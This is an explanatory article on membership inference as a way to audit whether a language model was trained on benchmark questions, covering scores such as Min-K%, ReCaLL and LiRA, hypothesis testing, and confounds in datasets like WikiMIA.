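# Membership inference as a test of whether a language model was trained on a benchmark

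## What a contamination audit asks and the statistics it uses

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a language model's ability is usually measured by the share it answers correctly. This measure assumes that the model has not been trained on the questions. Benchmark contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's examples or close variants of them. Most developers do not disclose their training data, so outsiders who suspect contamination have to look for traces of it in the model's behaviour. Membership inference is the main family of statistical methods for doing this. These methods use a model's output on a text to test whether the text was in the training data (a member) or not (a non-member).

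*Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a taxonomy of the problem, compares it to an exam where two students both score 92% but one had the answer key, and no one can tell which from the scores alone.

### How much contamination changes a score

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, measured the effect by deliberately contaminating four small open models, of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They put 100 test questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic word problems, into a fine-tuning run (further training on a small, chosen set of texts) and kept another 100 out as a control. Accuracy on the leaked questions rose by 25 points relative to the control, averaged over the four models and four training runs of each. On paraphrases of the leaked questions, which no model had seen, it rose by 19 points. Gains on the leaked wording ranged from 12.5 to 46 points, and part of the 46-point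 gain arose because fine-tuning damaged that model's arithmetic on everything except the leaked questions. Leaked questions also made up a tenth of the fine-tuning data, which is a large share.

A leak can have a much smaller effect when it is diluted in pretraining, the long first stage of training on bulk text. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models of up to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text that contained between zero and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed near those of uncontaminated models. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum, but they fell to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems. This appears to conflict with the 19 points that Opoku and Banahene found on paraphrases. A plausible reason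 for the difference is that the MATH models could solve almost none of the problems without reproducing memorised text, while the GSM8K models could already do much of the arithmetic.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) argues that whether a model saw an example is a separate question from how much that changed its score. Singh built tasks whose correct answers depend on private facts that nobody could work out from the tasks themselves. Singh then trained paired copies of two models, each copy on the facts for a different half of the tasks. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the kind of task. Membership inference tests only for exposure, so a positive result does not show how much the score was inflated.

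*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reported that Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, after answering one test question, goes on to write out other questions and answers from the same test set that were not in its input. When the researchers marked every recited item wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among four models. The drop is not an estimate of the causal effect of contamination, since the model might have solved some of those items anyway. For two of the other models, the same adjustment lowered the average by less than two points. An auditor needs a subtler signal when a model recites little or nothing.

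### When a search is enough

If the training corpus is public, an auditor can search it for the benchmark instead of inferring membership. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 46 terabytes of text and searched it for the test questions of 24 benchmarks. They cut each question into overlapping 50-character strings and counted it as contaminated when at least 80% of the strings occurred in the corpus. Of 1,000 sampled test questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, 13.2% counted as contaminated in the Pile, a widely used open corpus, and 27.7% in a newer web corpus, DCLM-baseline. Across all the benchmarks, 72.5% of the contaminated entries in the Pile had the correct answer alongside the question in the benchmark's own format.

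Searching training data for exact matches misses reworded test items. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). They found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, word for word in data for one of the later training stages. Ai2 has since fixed this error. They also looked for semantic duplicates, their term for training items that pose the same task in different words, and found at least one for every problem in the coding benchmark MBPP. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the confirmed duplicates. So even with an open corpus, it can be unclear whether an example counts as being in the training data, though people can check and debate the answer.

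Some researchers choose a model because they can search its training data directly. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) limits its main experiments to OLMo 2, an earlier Ai2 model, for this reason and because its authors knew of no reliable detection method that works across models. Membership inference is for cases where the developer has disclosed only part of the training corpus or none of it.

### What an auditor can measure

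Language models process and generate text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If each word in "Ice floats on water" is one token, a model might give "Ice" a probability of 1/64 as the first token, then "floats" 1/8, "on" 1/4 and "water" 1/2. The probability of the whole sentence is the product of these, 1/4,096.

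Products like this become unmanageably small for longer texts, so practitioners add logarithms instead. The sum is the log-likelihood, here about −8.32. The loss is the average per token with the sign reversed, and perplexity is the same quantity turned back into a plain number:

loss = −(log-likelihood) / (number of tokens) = 8.32 / 4 ≈ 2.08

perplexity = e^loss = 8

A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Training lowers the loss on the texts it uses. If repeated exposure raised the probability of "floats" from 1/8 to 1/2, the loss would fall to about 1.73 and the perplexity to about 5.7. An auditor who sees only the 5.7 cannot tell whether the sentence was in the training data or is so predictable that any competent model would assign it a low perplexity.

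An auditor's access to the model determines which of these numbers they can compute. With black-box access, the auditor sees only the text the model generates. Grey-box access adds the probabilities the model gives to tokens, and white-box access adds the weights, the model's internal parameters. Most methods in this field need grey-box access, but some commercial interfaces do not return the probabilities. The usage of these terms has shifted. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016), which set out the problem for machine learning, used "black-box" for models that returned a probability for every possible answer.

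### The membership game

Shokri and colleagues were worried about privacy. Someone who can show that a patient's record helped to train a model associated with a disease may have learned that the patient has the disease. The method relied on the observation that models often behave differently on their training data, most commonly because they have overfitted, meaning they fit the training examples more closely than other examples of the same kind. Its median accuracy in identifying membership was 94% against classifiers that Google's commercial service had trained on 10,000 shopping records. The literature still calls these methods "attacks" because they began as a privacy concern.

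Researchers evaluate such a method with a game, which *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states for language models. Someone flips a fair coin to decide whether to draw a text at random from the training data or from a set of non-members. The auditor receives the text and some access to the model, computes a membership score, and guesses "member" if the score falls on the right side of a threshold (below it, if the score is the loss). The game is fair only if members and non-members come from the same source in the same way (the IID assumption, for independent and identically distributed), since otherwise the auditor could win from the text alone.

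The true positive rate is the share of members that the auditor correctly calls members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that the auditor wrongly calls members. A more lenient threshold raises both, so the auditor misses fewer members but wrongly flags more non-members. The area under the curve (AUC) that plots one rate against the other summarizes the results across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random member looks more member-like than a random non-member. Suppose two members have losses of 1.7 and 2.4, and two non-members have losses of 2.1 and 2.6. The member has the lower loss in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

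AUC averages over all thresholds, so it can stay near 0.5 even when a score that is useless on most texts identifies a few heavily memorised ones with near certainty. Researchers therefore also report the true positive rate at a fixed low false positive rate, often 1%. At that setting, a score with no information identifies 1% of members, so identifying 10% would be a real but limited success.

### From one text to a whole benchmark

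An auditor uses a hypothesis test to judge whether a model trained on a set of benchmark examples. The test compares this suspect set with a reference set of texts the model is known not to have seen. Dataset inference, which pools many weak scores into one such test, is the best-known version. The null hypothesis is that the model did not train on the suspect set (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026, *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true.

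Zarzecki and colleagues follow earlier work in declaring a detection when the p-value falls below 0.1. If all the test's assumptions hold, that rule gives a false positive in about one in ten cases where the model was not trained on the benchmark. An auditor who checks twenty clean benchmarks should therefore expect two false positives. The chance that a model is clean also depends on how common contamination is and how often the test detects it, so a p-value of 0.05 does not mean a 5% chance that the model is clean. For example, if ten of 100 models are contaminated and a test at the 0.1 threshold detects half of those ten, it will on average flag five contaminated models and nine clean ones.

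A test's power is the share of real cases it detects, and readers need to know it to interpret a negative result. Opoku and Banahene's audit compares accuracy on a benchmark's original wording with accuracy on fresh rewrites. They simulated audits of 200 GSM8K questions with a planted ten-point advantage for the original wording. A simple rule, which requires the confidence interval for the advantage to exclude zero, flagged it 96% of the time. Their stricter rule, which also allows for rewrites that are harder than the originals, flagged it 5% of the time. A "no contamination found" under the stricter rule would therefore give almost no reassurance, even though the rule hardly ever flags a clean model.

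### Which split?

Many benchmarks have a training split, which the creators publish for developers to train on, and a test split, which they reserve for measuring performance. The phrase "trained on GSM8K" can refer to either split. Using the training split is usually legitimate, but training on the test split undermines the score.

Leaking the test set also has different consequences from training only on the training split. Opoku and Banahene report that Xiao and Cheng reanalyzed Llama-2-7B models fine-tuned under known conditions. Xiao and Cheng measured accuracy on original questions minus accuracy on paraphrases, relative to a clean model. The gap was 18.7 points where the test set had leaked and −1.2 points where the models had seen only the training split.

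Legitimate training can still affect benchmark scores. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning over short stories, accuracy also rose by about 20 points on the unseen half. It did not rise on a related benchmark, where the model scored near chance throughout. Developers also sometimes use training splits for evaluation. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 removed matches with any split of its evaluation benchmarks from one stage of the training data, because it evaluates on the training split of some benchmarks to get a larger sample.

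*Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024) ranks models by how much lower their perplexity is on a benchmark's training split than on its test split. A large gap suggests that the model was trained on the training split. But if the model was trained on both splits, the gap closes, and the model can look like one trained on neither.

Validation studies are biased towards training sets that developers have openly declared. To check a detector, researchers need models already known to have trained on particular data or not, and developers document their use of training splits far more readily than any use of test splits. In a typical case, the published mixture for OLMo 2's later training stages includes GSM8K and Competition Math, and Zarzecki and colleagues use the model to test whether detectors can distinguish the split used in training from the one that was not. Leaderboard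 readers want to know whether a model was trained on the test split, and good results on declared training sets do not show that a method can detect this.

### The open models that serve as test beds

Most of the known membership facts come from two families of models. Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023, is a set of models of different sizes that share one training recipe and one corpus, the Pile, a mixture of web pages, code, forum posts, parliamentary proceedings and other text. EleutherAI also published the order in which the models met the data and many checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved partway through training. Wang and colleagues use the Pythia checkpoint at step 97,000 of 143,000, just before the end of the first pass through the data. Texts from before that step are members and texts from after it are non-members, and the same shuffle determined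 which texts fell into each group.

OLMo, from Ai2, is equally open and has a more modern pipeline. Wang and colleagues apply their construction to the first generation, whose corpus is called Dolma. The second generation, according to Ai2's *OLMo 2* page, reaches 32 billion parameters and up to 6 trillion training tokens. It also went through post-training, the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Pythia had no such stages, so a detector validated only on Pythia is untested on the kind of model people use. On 30 November 2026, Ai2 added Olmicro, a set of five fully open base models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters (Wiggers, 2026, *Introducing Olmicro*).

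An open training corpus may still contain a given benchmark. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) injects items from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, into further training of a small Pythia model. The paper claims only to measure the effect of the added exposure, since the starting model may already have been trained on SQuAD data. This caution is justified, because Xu and colleagues found 2.8% of their sampled SQuAD passages in the Pile, Pythia's training corpus. The overlap can be much larger for OLMo 2. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a French-English model suite, reports that 24% of MMLU questions appear verbatim in OLMo 2's training data. Anyone who uses these models as clean controls has to check the benchmark item by item first.

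## Scores for a single example

The simplest membership score is the model's loss on a text, with any text below a threshold counted as a member. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, note that this rule wrongly flags many simple, predictable sentences. Most later scores compare the loss with an estimate of what it would have been if the model had not been trained on the text.

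### Loss, compression and surprising words

Suppose a model's training data included the question "Mia has 6 pens and buys 8 more. How many?" but not the sentence "All red pens are red; all blue pens are blue." The table gives invented probabilities for both, treating each word and its punctuation as one token.

| Question (member) | Probability | −log p | Easy sentence (non-member) | Probability | −log p |
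|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 0.002 | 6.21 | All | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| has | 0.20 | 1.61 | red | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 2.53 | pens | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| pens | 0.02 | 3.91 | are | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| and | 0.25 | 1.39 | red; | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| buys | 0.05 | 3.00 | all | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 2.30 | blue | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| more. | 0.60 | 0.51 | pens | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| How | 0.80 | 0.22 | are | 0.95 | 0.05 |
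| many? | 0.50 | 0.69 | blue. | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The question's loss is 22.37 / 10 = 2.24, and the easy sentence's loss is 1.64. A threshold of 2 misclassifies both. The second half of the easy sentence repeats the first half's pattern, so any competent model can continue it. The question stays harder to predict even after training, because nothing before "Mia" or "6" points to that name or number.

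One early correction divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a common file-compression program:

zlib ratio = loss / compressed length in bytes

zlib shortens repetitive text but has learned nothing from the model's training data, so the compressed length is a rough measure of how predictable the text is anyway. (Maini and colleagues use perplexity in place of the loss, on the same principle.) The question contains no repeated strings for zlib to exploit, and the program's fixed overhead turns its 41 characters into 49 bytes. The easy sentence shrinks from 45 characters to 39 bytes. The ratios are 0.0457 for the question and 0.0421 for the sentence.

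The non-member still looks more like a member, but its score is now only 8% lower than the member's, compared with 27% lower for the raw loss. zlib exploits literal repetition, whereas a language model can also predict text from grammar, stock phrases and general knowledge. The ratio also depends on text length, because the loss is an average per token while the compressed length grows with the text. A long text therefore scores lower than a short one with the same loss.

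Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, tried leaving out the easy parts of a text. Their hypothesis was that an unseen text tends to contain a few words that the model finds very unlikely, and that a text from the training data is less likely to contain such words. Their score, Min-K%, averages over only the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities:

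Min-K%(x) = average of log p(token) over the least likely k% of tokens

A higher score, closer to zero, suggests that the text was in the training data. The value of k was set to 20 after values between 10 and 50 were tried on held-out data, so the score for a ten-token text is the average log-probability of its two least likely tokens. For the question, these are "Mia" and "pens", which give −(6.21 + 3.91) / 2 = −5.06. For the easy sentence, they are "All" and "red", which give −4.26.

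Min-K% also gets the order wrong, because nothing in the easy sentence is as surprising as one particular first name. According to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), Min-K% often makes this mistake, classifying unseen text as training data when it consists of common words.

### Comparing a token with its alternatives

A probability of 0.002 for "Mia" looks low, but thousands of names could open a maths question, and "Mia" might still be the model's favourite. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, therefore compare each token with everything else the model could have predicted at that position:

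token score = (log p(token) − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average log-probability of a next token drawn from the model's distribution, and σ is the standard deviation of that log-probability. The final score is the average of the lowest k% of token scores, as in Min-K%.

Zhang and colleagues give an example with a vocabulary of ten tokens and two texts, in each of which the actual next token has a probability of 0.2. Suppose, with invented figures, that the other nine tokens in the first text share the remaining 0.8 equally. The actual token is then the most probable and scores +2.0. If another token in the second text has a probability of 0.72 and the other eight have 0.01 each, the actual token scores −0.57. Min-K% would give both tokens the same score.

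The theoretical argument for Min-K%++ is that training makes each training example a local maximum, more probable than its near neighbours. Zhang and colleagues derive this for continuous data and check it on an image generator, which assigns higher likelihood to its training images than to copies with single pixels changed. Text is not continuous, and they only posit that something similar holds for tokens. A token can also be the model's most probable prediction without memorisation, because it is the obvious next word.

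### Comparing with another model or another text

An auditor can also estimate a text's difficulty from a second model that has not trained on it. The rule that Maini and colleagues give is:

member if loss under the suspect model < loss under the reference model

Suppose a reference model has a loss of 2.80 on the question about Mia and 1.60 on the easy sentence. The suspect model's loss is 0.56 lower on the question and 0.04 higher on the sentence, so the rule classifies both correctly.

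A suitable reference model is hard to find. Two models that differ in size or training data will have different losses even on text that neither has seen. Maini and colleagues used models that had not trained on general web text, including three trained on synthetic text from GPT models. Such models are less likely to have seen the suspect text, but they are a poor guide to how a web-trained model would perform on it. Shi and colleagues instead used a smaller model from the same family, such as LLaMA-7B as the reference for LLaMA-65B. The training data then matches well, but the smaller model has usually trained on the suspect text too, so the comparison works only to the extent that it memorises less. This problem is worse for public benchmarks, because an auditor often cannot rule out contamination in the reference model either.

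In neighbour comparison, the auditor makes slightly altered copies of a text and compares the suspect model's loss on the original with its average loss on the copies. A model that has memorised a question containing "Mia has 6 pens" should assign that wording a higher probability than "Mia has 7 pens", though both are equally sensible. *Gap-K%* (2026) describes a version in which a masked language model, which fills in blanks, produces the alterations. Maini and colleagues also tried typos, deletions, extra white space and changes of case.

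Many alterations make a text worse as well as less familiar. Changing the last word of the easy sentence to "green" would break its pattern and raise the loss sharply, so the original would again look like a member. Shi and colleagues also note that neighbour comparison is the same as DetectGPT, a method for detecting machine-written text. If a language model wrote the benchmark's questions, they might score as members for that reason alone.

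Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ReCall*, leave the text unchanged and put other text in front of it. The prefix P consists of one or more texts that the model is known not to have seen, and the score is a ratio of two log-likelihoods (LL):

ReCaLL(x) = LL(x given P) / LL(x)

Log-likelihoods are negative, so a ratio above 1 means that the prefix made the text less likely. If the prefix moved the question's log-likelihood from −22.37 to −24.61, the ratio would be 1.10. A move from −16.43 to −16.76 for the easy sentence would give a ratio of 1.02. Xie and colleagues found that members tend to have higher ratios. They suggest that examples in a prompt act somewhat like further training. On this account, unfamiliar context makes a text the model has seen less likely by disturbing its memory of that text, an effect that doesn't occur with unseen texts.

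Their evaluation slightly favours the method because they tried prefixes of one to twelve texts and reported the best result for each setting. They did this because the test sets came with no separate data for choosing the number of texts. The content of the prefix also affects the scores. If its subject or style is closer to that of the non-members than to that of the members, it will make the non-members easier to predict and lower their ratios, and the two groups will separate for reasons unrelated to training. CoDeC, a later method, draws its context from the benchmark being tested.

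These refinements have added little on closely matched texts. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 scores without labelled training examples, and the older zlib ratio did best, with an average AUC of 0.68, against 0.56 for Min-K%++. Either the scores are crude or there is little to detect, and a stronger method can help to tell which.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) measures a text's difficulty by experiment. The auditor trains many reference models that resemble the suspect model, half of them with the text in their training data and half without it. The auditor then fits a bell curve (a normal distribution) to the losses of each half and works out how likely the suspect model's loss is under each curve:

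LiRA(x) = p_in(loss) / p_out(loss)

Suppose the models trained with the Mia question have an average loss of 2.2 on it, those trained without it average 2.7, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.2. The suspect model's loss of 2.24 is then about 14 times as likely under the curve for models trained with the question as under the curve for those trained without it. If the averages were 2.2 and 2.3, the ratio would be 1.03, which is almost no evidence either way.

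Each text gets its own pair of curves, so an easy sentence no longer looks suspicious just because it is easy. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) contrasts this with early attacks, which applied one threshold to all texts, and concludes that calibrating to each example greatly improves membership inference. *GLiRA* (2024) notes that the theoretical case for LiRA rests on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which states that no test detects more true cases at a given false positive rate than a likelihood ratio test. The lemma assumes that the tester knows both distributions exactly, whereas LiRA estimates them from a limited number of models. The guarantee also covers only tests that use the same measurement, here the average loss, so a method that extracted more information from the model could do better.

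An "offline" version needs less computation because it trains only the models that do not see the text. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) explains that the auditor then checks how extreme the suspect model's score would be for a non-member. In the example, a model trained without the question would have a loss of 2.24 or less about 1% of the time. The offline version lacks information about how members score, but the auditor does not have to train new models for each new text.

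Even so, an outsider cannot run either version on a large commercial model. Zhang, Bertran and Roth (2024), in *Order of Magnitude Speedups for LLM Membership Inference*, point out that the auditor has to know the model's architecture and training process well enough to repeat them, and that each repetition costs as much as training the original. The auditor also needs text from the same sources as the original training data, which is usually secret. Fully open models avoid the secrecy, but the attack is still so expensive that Wang and colleagues, who work with such models, left it out of their comparison.

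As a substitute, Zhang, Bertran and Roth train small models to predict, from the text alone, the average and spread of the scores the suspect model would give the text if it were a non-member. In their tests on fine-tuned models of up to 7 billion parameters, this matched or beat LiRA with as little as 6% of the computation. The comparison somewhat favors their method, since LiRA had only four reference models in at least some of the tests. Their method also needs many unseen texts from the same source as the suspect ones, which a benchmark auditor rarely has.

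### LiRA at scale

In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran LiRA on models small enough to train repeatedly. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text from the public corpus C4. For each experiment, they fixed a pool of texts and trained every reference model on a random half of it. Each text was therefore a member for about half the models, so they could use the same reference models to test every text in the pool. Members and non-members also came from the same source, as a fair test requires.

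Most of the experiments used 128 reference models. More would hardly have helped, because when Hayes and colleagues doubled the number from 256 to 512, the AUC rose by only 0.2%.

They first trained models conventionally, with a single pass over the data and about 20 tokens per parameter. LiRA beat chance at every model size but never reached an AUC of 0.7.

| Parameters of the model under test | AUC of LiRA |
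|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

These figures show no steady trend with model size, but the larger models were also trained on more data. When Hayes and colleagues trained models of every size on the same 8.3 million texts, the larger models revealed more about their training data. Neither pattern is a firm basis for predictions about commercial models, which are far larger and often train on many more tokens per parameter.

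Repetition made a clearer difference. The AUC for a 44-million-parameter model was 0.620 after one pass over its data and 0.744 after two passes over half the data, which is the same total amount of training. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* similarly found that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio of a model's loss on test data to its loss on training data, and repeated passes raise that ratio. A benchmark that occurs once in a large corpus should therefore be much harder to detect than one that a developer used several times.

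Hayes and colleagues also tested how reliable a verdict on a single text is. They trained 127 copies of a 302-million-parameter model on the same set of about 500,000 texts, changing only the random seed that set the order of the data, and ran LiRA on each copy. The AUC was stable at about 0.75, but the verdicts on individual texts varied. With thresholds set for a 2% false positive rate, the verdicts on 18.4% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. LiRA labelled each of these texts a member for about half the copies and a non-member for the rest, although every copy had trained on it.

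Forgetting may be part of the reason. In a separate experiment, texts from late in training tended to be easier to detect than texts from early on, so reshuffling the data changes which members are easy to detect. An auditor has only the one suspect model and cannot tell whether a verdict would have been the same if the data had been shuffled differently. A correct "member" verdict on one benchmark question may therefore be partly luck, even with the strongest method available.

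Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily LiRA identified a text and how readily the model completed it from its opening words. An auditor who can't get a model to recite a benchmark might therefore still be able to use membership scores to detect that the model was trained on it.

These experiments suggest that membership is hard to detect in large part because the signal is weak. Attacks that use carefully calibrated reference models do better than chance, but after one ordinary pass through the data, a typical member looks much like a non-member. The scores that take little compute use less information, so they are unlikely to give reliable verdicts on single questions in the same conditions.

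### What the model's interface has to provide

All these scores require the probabilities the model assigns to text the auditor supplies. An interface that returns probabilities only for words the model generates is not enough, because the benchmark question is part of the input.

| Score | What the interface must return | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, zlib ratio | Loss on the supplied text | Nothing beyond standard software |
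| Min-K% | Probability of each supplied token | Nothing |
| Min-K%++ | Probability of every token in the vocabulary, at each position | Nothing |
| Reference comparison | Loss on the supplied text | A similar model that has not trained on the text |
| Neighbour comparison | Loss on the text and on each altered copy | A way to make natural-looking alterations |
| ReCaLL | Loss on the text, with and without the prefix | Texts known to be unseen |
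| LiRA | Loss on the supplied text | Many reference models with a similar design and similar data |

Closed models have sometimes met the lighter requirements. In 2023, Shi, Ajith and colleagues computed Min-K% on text-davinci-003, a closed GPT-3 model, to look for copyrighted books in its training data. In 2024, *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* noted that closed models such as GPT-3 did not provide the full distribution over the vocabulary, which Min-K%++ requires. Neither case is evidence of what the leading closed models offered in late 2026. Providers can change or withdraw these features, so an auditor has to check each model's interface before choosing a score.

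For copyright disputes in which the model's interface doesn't provide loss values, Maini and colleagues propose that a trusted third party, such as a law enforcement agency, obtain them from the developer and run the test. A benchmark's creators could seek a similar arrangement, but they would need the developer's cooperation or legal power to compel it.

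## Text differences that pass for membership

LiRA compares models trained with and without the same text. An auditor who cannot train models has to compare different texts instead: the suspect set and an unseen reference set. The gap between their average scores then has two parts:

gap in scores = effect of training on the suspect set + difference between the texts themselves

The auditor can measure only the total gap between members and non-members, which combines the effect of training with any difference in how easy the texts are. Under the IID assumption, both sets are drawn at random from the same source, so neither is systematically easier and any gap beyond chance must come from training. As Wang and colleagues put it, if members and non-members have the same distribution and the model holds no information about the members, no attack can be right more than half the time.

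In their example of a failure, every text in an ordinary training set is given the opening phrase "The quick, brown fox jumps", while the validation set is left unchanged. Anyone can then separate the two sets almost perfectly by looking for the phrase, without a model. The phrase also distorts scores that use a model. Suppose a model that trained on neither set has an average loss of 2.5 on ten-token texts from either set. If the phrase adds five tokens with a total −log p of 5, the average loss on texts that contain it falls to 30 / 15 = 2.0. If the losses of individual texts vary by much less than 0.5, the AUC is close to 1, even though the model has no information about either set.

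A larger sample doesn't help, because it only strengthens the evidence for a difference that has nothing to do with training. A tiny p-value is evidence that the two sets score differently, but inferring anything about training data from that difference depends entirely on the IID assumption.

Researchers who trained their own small models could randomly split the data into members and non-members before training. Those who test a released language model usually have to assemble the two groups afterwards, from informed guesses about what the developer used. *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-hoc collection.

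### WikiMIA

The best-known post-hoc dataset is WikiMIA, which Shi, Ajith and colleagues built to test Min-K%. Its non-members are 394 Wikipedia pages about events, all created after the start of 2023. Its members are 394 event pages from before 2017, which many models had probably trained on, since their developers used copies of Wikipedia. This design was appealing because the non-member labels were certain. A model released in 2022 cannot have trained on an article about an event in 2023. Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72 on WikiMIA, compared with 0.67 for plain perplexity.

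Members and non-members can differ in other ways even when both are labelled correctly. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, measured the effect of time by changing only the non-members. On the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the Min-K% attack had an AUC of 0.517 when the non-members were Wikipedia articles from the Pile's own test split, and 0.719 when they were articles created from August 2023 onwards. The AUC of an attack that uses a reference model for comparison rose from 0.579 to 0.796.

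Duan and colleagues link the rise to how much wording the non-members share with the training data. On average, more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in the ordinary non-members also occurred in the training data, compared with 13.9% in the recent articles. Articles about new events contain new names and phrases, which are harder for the model to predict.

### Guessing without the model

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that blind baselines, which guess membership from the text alone, can distinguish WikiMIA's members from its non-members. One baseline extracted the dates from each text and guessed "member" if the latest was before 2023. At a 5% false positive rate, it identified 52.3% of members, while the best published attack, Min-K%++, identified 43.2% using the model's probabilities. A bag-of-words classifier,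 which uses the words in a text but ignores their order, identified 94.7%.

Das and colleagues found blind baselines that beat the best published attack on seven other datasets too.

| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (book excerpts) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wikipedia | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
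| Temporal arXiv (research papers) | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | Members found at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, adjacent months | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (captioned images) | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg (old books) | Members found at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

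Some of these margins are tiny, and Duan and colleagues built the two "temporal" datasets to show the effect of dates. But the WikiMIA result is not in doubt, because Meeus and colleagues independently got an AUC of 0.99 on that dataset from word counts. The most predictive words were mostly years, such as 2014, 2022 and 2023.

If a blind baseline beats an attack on a dataset, that dataset can't show whether the attack detects membership, because a method can score high on it without any information from the model. The attack may still detect membership to some degree.

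### The reversal experiment

Maini and colleagues tested Min-K% more directly. They replaced the old articles in the WikiMIA design, the supposed members, with Wikipedia text from the Pile's validation split, which Pythia had not trained on. They kept the post-2023 articles as the reference set. Since neither set was in the training data, a score that depended only on membership would have had an AUC of about 0.5.

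Min-K% had an AUC of about 0.7, much the same as on the original design. Its AUC fell to about 0.5 on the Pile's Wikipedia training and validation texts, which cover the same period. The age of the articles is therefore enough to explain Min-K%'s success on WikiMIA, although a small part of that success could still come from training.

The same error is easy to make with benchmarks. An auditor might compare a 2021 benchmark with questions written last month, because the model cannot have seen the new ones. The older questions could then be classified as members even if the model never trained on them. Comparing a benchmark's own training and test splits can also mislead, because its creators may have chosen the questions for each split differently.

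Researchers kept using WikiMIA after these findings. The papers *Gap-K%* and *PDR* (2026) propose new scores and evaluate them on it, though they also use MIMIR, a dataset from Duan and colleagues that takes members and non-members from the same source. A successor, WikiMIA-24, has the same flaw. In *FiMMIA*, Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025) got a blind AUC of 0.999 on it, while the best reported attack had scored 0.998.

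### Subtler differences

Text differences shrink a great deal when members and non-members are close in date. Meeus and colleagues compared arXiv papers from February 2023, just before a model's data cutoff, with papers from March 2023, and word counts separated the two groups with an AUC of only 0.534. In a similar dataset, Das and colleagues still found that March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", which came out that month, or a label for submissions to a computer-vision conference with a March deadline.

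Formatting can separate members from non-members even when the texts are equally old. The Project Gutenberg dataset contains only books first published between 1850 and 1910, but the non-members were added to the website after February 2019, and at some point the site had changed the links in its prefaces from ".htm" to ".html". Das and colleagues used details like this to identify 55.1% of members at a 1% false positive rate. They still identified 16.6% from the text of the books alone. Meeus and colleagues cut off the first and last tenth of each book and got an AUC of 0.89, with old spellings such as "mediæval" among the predictive words. In benchmarks, differences in answer labels, spacing and mathematical notation could also separate members from non-members.

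Short texts tend to have a higher loss per token because a model has little context for the first few words. The sentence about red and blue pens in the previous section averaged a loss of 1.64 per token over its ten tokens, but 2.78 over the first five. If the reference questions are shorter than the suspect ones, the suspect set can therefore look like training data.

In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) compared the same members with two sets of non-members. The members were twelve famous lines, such as the openings of novels, that occur in OLMo 2's pretraining data. On the 1-billion-parameter model, the loss had an AUC of 0.83 when the non-members were copies of those lines with a word or two changed, and 0.94 when they were newly composed modern sentences. With only twelve lines, the confidence intervals overlap, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

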